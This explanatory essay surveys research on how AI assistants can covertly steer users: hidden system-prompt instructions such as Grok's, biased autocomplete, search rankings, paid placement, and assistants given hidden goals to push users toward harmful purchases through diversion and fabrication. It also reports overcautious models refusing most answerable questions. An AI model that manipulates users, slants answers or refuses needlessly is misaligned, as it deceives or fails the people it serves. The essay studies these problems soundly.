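The company that deploys a model can bias its answers through instructions that users don't normally see. In February 2025, users got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to display its instructions, which told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. One of xAI's co-founders said that an employee had made the change without asking, and xAI removed the instruction. The instruction only left sources out, so someone reading a single answer could not have seen what was missing.

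Governments can require by law that AI systems favor certain views. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values", and reporters found in January 2025 that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Users can at least see a refusal like this. Governments and others can also plant web pages for assistants to find.

A system's output is sometimes slanted without anyone intending it. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that when researchers typed the Spanish for "men need" into Google, autocomplete suggested that men need to have sexual relations. The study attributes such biases largely to training data, most of which people wrote.

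### Paid placement in ChatGPT

Advertisers can now pay to appear in ChatGPT, but OpenAI says they can't pay to change its answers. The company launched ads in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. The ads now run in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

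Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that ChatGPT's ad system uses a language model to work out what a person wants from several turns of conversation and to run an auction among advertisers. In an October report in Malayalam, the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) cites OpenAI's assurance that ads stay separate from answers and don't influence them. There appears to be no documented case of an advertiser paying to slant ChatGPT's own answers.

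A reader can discount an ad that she recognizes as one. But for someone looking for a part for a discontinued pump, a seller's ad may be the only source on her screen besides the AI's answer. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in September of "Sponsored Agents", which let a person who clicks on an ad chat with a business's sponsored agent. The buyer could then get all her follow-up answers from the seller's agent.

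Advertising also gives OpenAI a financial reason to let ordinary answers drift in its advertisers' favor. This isn't evidence that the answers have drifted, but users would have trouble telling if they had.

### Autocomplete that takes a side

Some of the best evidence that people can adopt a slant without noticing comes from studies of writing tools. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad.

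In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had received the favorable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical suggestions shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual standards of psychology.

Some of the same researchers followed this up with two more experiments on a total of 2,582 people. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published them in Science Advances in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some had help from GPT-3.5, which offered phrases of about 24 words in favor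 of testing. Others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group had neither.

People who wrote with biased AI suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the control group did. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

The fixed list had a weaker effect. This matters for applying the result to assistants because a patient reading an answer about her wrist is in much the same position as someone reading the list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that autocomplete influences people partly by getting them to put the biased view into their own writing, and most people who ask an assistant a question don't do that.

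The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. The views of people who used the biased assistant, this time based on GPT-4, shifted toward its position, while the control group's did not change.

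Few people noticed the AI's influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

#### Why the warnings failed

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the bias before they started writing and told others right after they finished. Neither group's views shifted less than those of people who were told nothing. Science News reports that the team also tested a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, and it didn't help either.

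Warnings did help in the experiments by Vicente and Matute, where people had a rule to check the AI against. Participants classified tissue samples for an invented disease according to whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI helping them repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. A general warning about possible errors and bias led participants to pick up less of the AI's bias, but they still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

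The essay writers had no such rule. Warning people that an adviser is biased gives them a reason to move their opinions back, but no way to work out how far. The two studies also differ in that one measured attitudes and the other counted mistakes, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, a general disclaimer will be little help to someone who asks an uncontested question.

### Search rankings and undecided voters

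Researchers studied steering before chatbots were common. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results could change how undecided people intended to vote. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's team, reports a total of 4,556 participants in the US and India. Smithsonian Magazine's *Search Engines Can Sway Undecided Voters* describes Kadoodle, the mock search engine that the Americans used. Everyone could look for information on the candidates, but the engine gave higher rankings to pages that favored one candidate.

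Biased search rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. These percentages are relative, so if 50 out of 100 people favor a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift is 20%.

The Indian experiment took place during a real national election. According to Brookings' *Can search results swing an election*, the participants had not yet voted and were choosing among Rahul Gandhi, Narendra Modi and Arvind Kejriwal. They had presumably heard a good deal about all three, so rankings can also influence people who know something about the candidates.

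Further experiments have supported the basic result. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, found a 39.0% shift in a replication, part of a project with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all*, extended the work to nonpolitical topics. But much of the supporting evidence comes from Epstein's own team, which describes its *Multiple Platforms Effect* paper as the 13th in a series. The experiments also can't show that any real search engine favors a candidate. Participants used one mock engine for a few minutes, with no campaign or friend to contradict it.

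A 2021 study by Tim Draws and colleagues casts doubt on the explanation. They gave people with mild opinions search results that were balanced overall, and varied only how much the ranking favored one side's pages. The order had no detectable effect on attitudes. An exploratory analysis suggested that people instead adopted whichever view was more common among the pages they read. For the wrist patient, this would mean that leaving facts out matters more than listing surgery first.

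Unlike the autocomplete warnings, alerts about biased rankings worked fairly well. In the 2018 study, an alert cut the shift from 39.0% to 22.1%, and a more detailed one cut it to 13.8%. Alternating between pages for each candidate removed the effect. People who saw an alert spent more time on lower-ranked results, where they could find the other side's case. Users who get a single answer from an assistant have no lower-ranked results to read.

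A single answer may also discourage people from looking elsewhere. In one experiment in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, people who saw a biased answer in a box above their search results clicked on 21% fewer results than people who saw no box. The shift in voting preferences was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Assistants with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that secretly worked against their users. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. The purchase decisions were about a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product with a low initial price and costly subscription fees. The products had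 no brand names, so participants couldn't rely on reputation.

Participants rated all four options, talked to a GPT-4o assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. One assistant had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden target, earning 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same target and a list of psychological tactics.

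| | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different purchase figures, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how many people changed their choices. A company could therefore steer its users by simply instructing its assistant to do so, without expertise in psychology.

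In conversations about purchases, the assistant with the list of tactics diverted attention much more often than it fabricated information. Sabour and colleagues classified 23.1% of its responses as diversion and 3.9% as containing fabricated information.

Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. In open comments about purchases, 13.2% of those who had talked to the assistant with a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. The researchers never asked directly about suspicions, so more people may have had them. All the choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money.

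### Why one user can't see the tilt

People can't notice that an answer is slanted unless they have some idea of what a balanced one would contain. Someone whose sister wore a splint for carpal tunnel syndrome might wonder why the assistant barely mentions splints, but a patient who has never heard of the condition has nothing to compare the answer with.

Jakesch and colleagues found that when an AI's suggestions agreed with what people already thought about social media, only 10% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% when the suggestions contradicted their views. Holding an opposing view seems to give people something to compare the suggestions against, but most people who held one still missed the imbalance. The comparison between the two groups is imperfect because the researchers asked people about their earlier views only after the task.

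A single answer can't reveal a tilt, even to a suspicious user. Suppose that when listing treatments, a fair assistant puts surgery first half the time and a tilted one does so 70% of the time. The tilted assistant is then only 1.4 times as likely as the fair one to put surgery first in any given answer. But if 100 people ask the same question and 70 of them get surgery first, that is four standard deviations above the 50 expected from a fair assistant, and very unlikely to be chance.

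Comparing answers from several models can reveal bias, because an instruction given to one company's model wouldn't affect another's. But the comparison can't show which model is right, and it misses any bias that all of them learned from similar training data. Auditors can instead change one detail of a question, such as the name of a manufacturer or a politician, and see whether the rest of the answer changes. Personalization makes these comparisons harder, because people with different histories may get different answers for good reasons.

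### Whether steering is strongest on uncontested questions

Steering therefore seems to have the most effect on uncontested questions, where people have no existing view or other source to counter it. But most of these experiments used topics on which people already had views or could have looked for other information, so they provide little direct evidence for this.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test, in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave them topics that few people know about, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 (a wildlife law) and covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to end). Participants questioned a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. They used it much like an ordinary assistant, and in about 81% of their first messages they asked what the topic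 was.

Fisher and colleagues found that people's opinions generally moved toward the model's slant, even when it clashed with their own party. The results were the same among people who had said they knew nothing about the topic, which shows that steering can shape an opinion as it first forms. If people without prior knowledge are easier to steer, the effect should be larger in this group, but the researchers report only that the findings did not change.

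The supposedly neutral model also moved people from both parties toward the liberal position on the topics that liberals tend to support. The model may have had an unintended tilt, or accurate information might have moved the participants the same way, since they were learning about these topics for the first time. Without an agreed standard for a fair answer, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

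In a second task, the same people acted as a mayor and divided a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They had firmer grounds for an opinion on this task, but the models still influenced them. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations. For example, the conservative model talked more about security.

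Other results also count against a simple version of the inference. Sabour and colleagues found more harmful shifts on purchases than on emotional problems, where people have their own experience, but the same was true of people who talked to the helpful assistant. Compared with that group, harmful shifts among people whose assistant had a hidden goal were about 33 percentage points higher for purchases and 30 points higher for emotional problems. The figures in the abstract instead give a larger increase for emotional problems. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found shifts on the death penalty, an issue that most adults have heard people argue about.

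Noticing bias may not do much to reduce its influence. About 54% of the people who used Fisher and colleagues' slanted models recognized the bias, and they were influenced about as much as those who didn't. Epstein and Li report that in one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6% who recognized the bias in the rankings shifted further than the rest. Neither study randomly assigned who noticed the bias, but the results suggest that a competing source helps mainly by supplying another answer, and less by making people suspicious of the first one.

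The best remaining argument for the inference concerns what happens after the conversation, which nearly all these studies did not measure. A person steered on an obscure supplement may hear about it again only from the same assistant. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, also from Epstein's team, found that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produced larger shifts. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their judgments became more biased over 300 trials.

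On many uncontested questions, such as what a patient's bicarbonate level means, nobody has a reason to steer the answer. But a seller gains if she buys its supplement, and a campaign gains if she votes for its bond measure. Answers can also tilt by accident, and developers are probably less likely to find such a tilt in answers about supplements than in answers about presidential candidates.

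## What can make up for a missing second source

Another AI model, a warning, a vetted text, a doctor's comment or a rule for AI companies can help a person with an uncontested question, but they address different problems. Another source provides some competition for the assistant's answer. A reminder to report what the doctor said supplies feedback. Teaching the person about the subject beforehand would strengthen a weak prior belief, though few people study a subject like the anion gap before they need it. A warning addresses none of the three conditions. At best, it leads the person to give the answer less weight, without providing another answer.

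### A second opinion from another model

The quickest way to get a competing source is to ask another company's assistant the same question. Comparing the answers can expose a fault in one model, but it helps much less against correlated errors, which are mistakes that different models tend to make on the same questions. These can come from similar training data or from searches that return the same poor page.

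In the earlier bond-measure example, a message of 80 raised the estimate of a voter with a weak prior from 50 to 74 and cut her SD from 30 to 13.4. Suppose the message came from an assistant, and a second, equally reliable assistant also answers 80. How much she learns from the second answer depends on how closely the two assistants' errors are correlated.

| Second answer | Justified estimate | Justified SD |
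|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 74 | 13.4 |
| Errors correlated at 0.6 | 75 | 12.2 |
| Independent of the first | 77 | 10.0 |

If she assumes the answers are independent, she ends up at 77 with an SD of 10 in all three cases. When the second answer is a copy of the first, it adds no information, but she still becomes noticeably more certain.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, at least for small models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 of them on rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. Under the standard formula, *n* correlated estimates are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) independent ones. Thirty estimates from different models were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, while thirty from a single model, whose errors correlated at 0.91, were worth about 1.1.

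Larger models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Some wrong options are more tempting, so two people who were both wrong might also choose the same answer more than a third of the time.

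*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. But a user can't know in advance which model is best, and a vote might still beat a model picked at random. In medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models, and all three chose the same wrong option on 1.5% to 9% of questions.

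In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave 32 real medical cases, nearly all with X-rays or other images, to seven assistants through their consumer interfaces. All seven failed 11 of the cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases most of them chose the same wrong option. In one case without an image, alarming symptoms had a harmless explanation, but six of the seven assistants recommended the same tests for serious disease.

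This set of cases probably exaggerates how alike assistants are. Doctors picked cases they expected AI to fail, and several of the wrong options were answers that assistants had given when they had no options to choose from. Over all 32 cases, pairs of assistants had the same result (pass or fail) 74.4% of the time on average, not far above the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. Sharma and colleagues say they may charge AI developers for testing on the cases they have kept private.

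*LiveMedBench* (2026) reports less overlap. It compared each model's 100 lowest-scoring cases, and the average similarity score of 0.24 implies that two models shared roughly 39 of them. The researchers call this low, but in a test of 1,000 cases, two models would share only about 10 by chance.

Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. If two models are each wrong on 10% of four-option questions and their errors are independent, only about 0.4% of the answers they share will be wrong. If instead each model is wrong on half of the questions the other gets wrong, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, about 3.4% of shared answers will be wrong. That is a third of each model's own error rate, but about eight times what a user who assumed independence would expect.

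Asking the same model again is a weaker check. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took eight answers to each medical exam question from a small model, Qwen3-8B. All eight matched on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked an older model, GPT-4.1, hard science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time.

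Looking for contrary evidence worked somewhat better. When Wang and colleagues had the system search for evidence against its unanimous answer and then answer again, it abandoned 14% to 26.5% of wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones.

People also give agreement more weight than it deserves. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, with advice from one, three or five simulated AI advisers. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. Having three advisers instead of one improved decisions by three or four percentage points on two of the three tasks, and having five brought no further gain. When all three advisers were wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. When one of the three disagreed with the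 wrong answer, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed an AI more when its readings of different kinds of data agreed, although the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether or not the readings agreed. Similar answers from a single model can have the same effect. A participant in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) saw ten overlapping responses to one question and concluded that the model was "pretty reliable".

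A second model is therefore most useful when it disagrees with the first. The patient can't tell which one is right, but she learns that the matter isn't settled and that she should ask her doctor.

### Uncertainty in the answer itself

If an assistant hedged only when it was wrong, users would need another source much less. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this ideal by adding hedges to only the AI messages that were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, and they still accepted most of the right ones. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty worked less well. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for wrong messages they flagged, and from 87% to 49% for right messages they flagged by mistake. The comparisons involving these hedges were not statistically significant, partly because few messages had them.

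Models seldom signal their errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge is therefore a reason for some doubt, but the absence of one is hardly reassuring. When a question left out something essential, models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted. A patient who forgets to mention that she takes a diuretic needs that kind of caveat.

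Suppose an assistant that hedges at these rates explains 1,000 lab results and gets 50 of them wrong. It hedges about 12 of the wrong explanations and 105 of the correct ones. If each hedge reduced acceptance as much as the model's own hedges did in the collaboration experiment, hedging would prevent about two false beliefs and lead about 40 people to reject a correct explanation. The rates come from different tasks, so these totals are only illustrative. But as assistants become more accurate, a growing share of their hedges will be on correct answers unless they also get better at recognizing their errors.

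Displays of uncertainty can also discourage people from checking the AI's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several displays in an experiment with medical questions. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relationships stated in the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have treated the AI's account of its own reliability as a substitute for an outside source.

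### Warnings about AI and about the question

General warnings can lower trust without helping people decide when to rely on an answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment with 500 US adults. A baseline group saw example health conversations with only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. Four other groups first read cards about specific risks, each with an example of a bad answer. The cards covered either AI in general or its use in health, with or without an explanation of how language models work.

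Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who had read the cards. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Card readers averaged 3.85 on confidence, compared with 3.97 for the baseline group, a difference that could be due to chance. Many wrote that they should verify important information, but few described what they would verify or how.

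The cards did correct some misplaced trust. In the baseline group, the people who knew least about AI trusted it most, and the cards brought such people's trust closer to that of the better informed. For medical questions, the cards also shifted preferences toward ordinary web search, which could give users a competing source. But Zhou and colleagues told participants that it could lead to Reddit or YouTube as well as to official sites.

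The experiment measured attitudes but didn't test whether anyone's decisions improved. Participants were also paid to read the cards, which ordinary users could skip. People can't tell from a general warning which answer to doubt, and the experiment's results fit those for biased autocomplete, where warnings failed to reduce the AI's influence.

A warning about a particular question is more informative. For data voids, Google has used a banner above its search results to warn users that some results might not be reliable. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million searches that people had shared on social media. This banner appeared on 0.021% of them in October 2023, on 0.015% in March 2024 and on none in September 2024. The average quality of the results had barely changed, so Google may have dropped the banner.

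The banner also appeared inconsistently while it lasted. Every four or five hours, the researchers repeated 301 searches that had once triggered it. On average, 3.2% of the searches that showed the banner in one round no longer showed it in the next, and nothing in the results explained why. A search restricted to one website never triggered the banner, even when that site had the lowest possible quality score.

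Robertson and colleagues then trained a model on Google's decisions and used it to look for data voids without a banner. The model classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of results pages as low-quality voids, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had labeled. The share is probably different for ordinary searches, because the search terms in the study came from social media, where people often share them to promote a conspiracy theory.

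A banner warns the user that she may not have a reliable source, but it doesn't supply one. An assistant could give the same warning, since it has access to the pages its search returned, though the assistants that Guerra and colleagues tested usually didn't.

### Answers drawn from a vetted text

Grounding means having an assistant answer from a chosen text, such as an official guide. It gives the user a competing source if she can open the text herself and its writers did not rely on the same model.

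Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot* tested this on 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election. Each voter answered five multiple-choice questions about one of three ballot measures, which covered the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. Half had the official voter guide on screen, and the others had a GPT-4o mini chatbot that answered from the guide. Each correct answer earned 20 cents.

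On questions whose answers were deep in the guide, chatbot users made fewer errors (10.6%) than readers (24.3%). They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. On basic questions, whose answers were on the first page or two, the chatbot made no detectable difference to errors or to high confidence in wrong answers.

Confident errors may have dropped because the chatbot helped people find the right answer, rather than because people became better at judging their own knowledge. Errors of all kinds fell by just over half, while average confidence stayed about the same. The benefit was gone a week later, when the two groups did equally well on a similar quiz without the guide or the chatbot.

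Both groups drew on the same vetted text, so the experiment can't show how a grounded chatbot compares with an ordinary one. Few niche products also have a source as suitable as the guide, which contains an impartial analysis, arguments for and against each measure, and rebuttals. A chatbot that conveys all of these gives the user opposing views within one source.

Grounding also fails if the text is flawed and the model doesn't notice. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering questions and documents so that, for example, the facts contradicted each other or a crucial one was missing. The best score for refusing and giving the right reason was 73.0% with single documents and 47.4% with several. Companies have since replaced the models tested.

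For a lab result, the vetted text could be the hospital's explanation of the test. This would prevent some general errors, but the explanation wouldn't mention that the patient takes a diuretic.

### A clinician's comment and a later check

A clinician who reads the patient's record can provide information that a general text lacks. If the Friday result came with the comment "These two values are close to normal, and your diuretic probably explains them", the patient would have a competing source before she asked an AI assistant.

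Such a comment is valuable partly because doctors and models tend to go wrong for different reasons. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that doctors make more errors when tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Models invent facts and can change their answer when the same information is reordered. But models learn from text that doctors wrote, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Only testing doctors and models on the same cases can show how far their errors overlap.

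A doctor's comment is less independent if the doctor relied on AI to write it. Stanford Health Care has given its doctors an AI tool that drafts explanations of test results for patients. Doctors who check a draft may still miss its errors. Wang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which wrong AI suggestions reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had trained in using AI.

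Some of the benefit may not require a personal comment. Brian Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues reported in 2018 that people saw slightly abnormal results as less urgent when a chart marked the point at which many doctors start to worry. The results were imaginary, and no assistant was involved. For a more direct test, researchers could randomly release real results with or without a comment, then ask patients a few days later what they believed about the result and whether they had asked an AI about it.

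Feedback would have to come from a later check. If a patient asks the assistant a medical question on Friday, it could ask her on Tuesday what her doctor concluded, compare that with its own answer and point out any difference. It should follow up with every patient, because one who was falsely reassured has no reason to return on her own.

The evidence for such reminders is indirect. In the puzzle experiments by Cameron Jones and colleagues, people trusted an assistant less once feedback exposed its errors, though many still followed it. In the BallotBot experiment, a random half of the participants saw their quiz scores before all of them said how much money they would want for answering another question. Among people who knew little about the measure, the chatbot lowered this price from 47 cents by about 6 cents, but only if they had seen their score. They apparently needed to know how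 well they had done to judge how useful the chatbot was.

Reminders also have a drawback, because the patient has to share more medical information with a company.

### Developers' guidelines and medical-device law

Some of the guidelines that AI companies publish for their models' behavior directly address uncontested questions. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis or omission, and to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks them not to convey more or less confidence than they have, and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It asks for care because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all toward one view could affect a whole society.

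These documents state what the companies want, and measured behavior can be quite different. Sharma and colleagues tested seven assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, and none expressed uncertainty, asked for better images or declined to answer on any case it failed. The cases were unusually hard, but hard cases are where a patient most needs to know that the assistant is unsure. Even if assistants followed the documents perfectly, it would take experiments on people to establish that users form more accurate beliefs.

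Whether medical-device law covers a product depends largely on what the product is for. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and EU law also relies on the maker's intended purpose. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A company can therefore offer a general assistant that explains lab results without presenting it as a diagnostic device, although regulators can also consider how the product works and how the company promotes it.

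The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that the software serves health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software for patients doesn't qualify. Congress thus treated the user's ability to check a recommendation as a safeguard, and a patient with no competing source lacks that ability. Device approval could reduce the number of wrong answers, but she would still have no way to recognize the ones that remained.

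### What caution costs

A refusal prevents a false belief only if the person doesn't get a worse answer elsewhere. The Model Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Putting no answer above a wrong one makes sense for someone who can wait a few days to see a doctor. It is less helpful to someone without a regular doctor, who may turn to a seller's page or a stranger's post.

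Models can also refuse far too often. Muhamed and colleagues found that GPT-4o, now an old model, answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. Counting only wrong answers would have made the model seem very safe and hidden these unnecessary refusals.

Caution does the most harm when someone urgently needs the correct answer. If ChatGPT had told Ayrin Santoso only that it couldn't give medical advice, her mother might have kept blaming fatigue for her vision loss instead of going to a hospital.

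The Friday patient's question is less urgent, but an assistant can offer her more than a disclaimer. It can explain that small deviations are common, ask about diuretics and earlier results, and list the symptoms that would justify a call before Tuesday. It can also suggest specific questions for the doctor, such as whether a diuretic explains the bicarbonate result and whether her potassium needs checking. If the assistant refuses to answer, she will probably turn to a search engine, where the first thing she reads may be another AI's summary.
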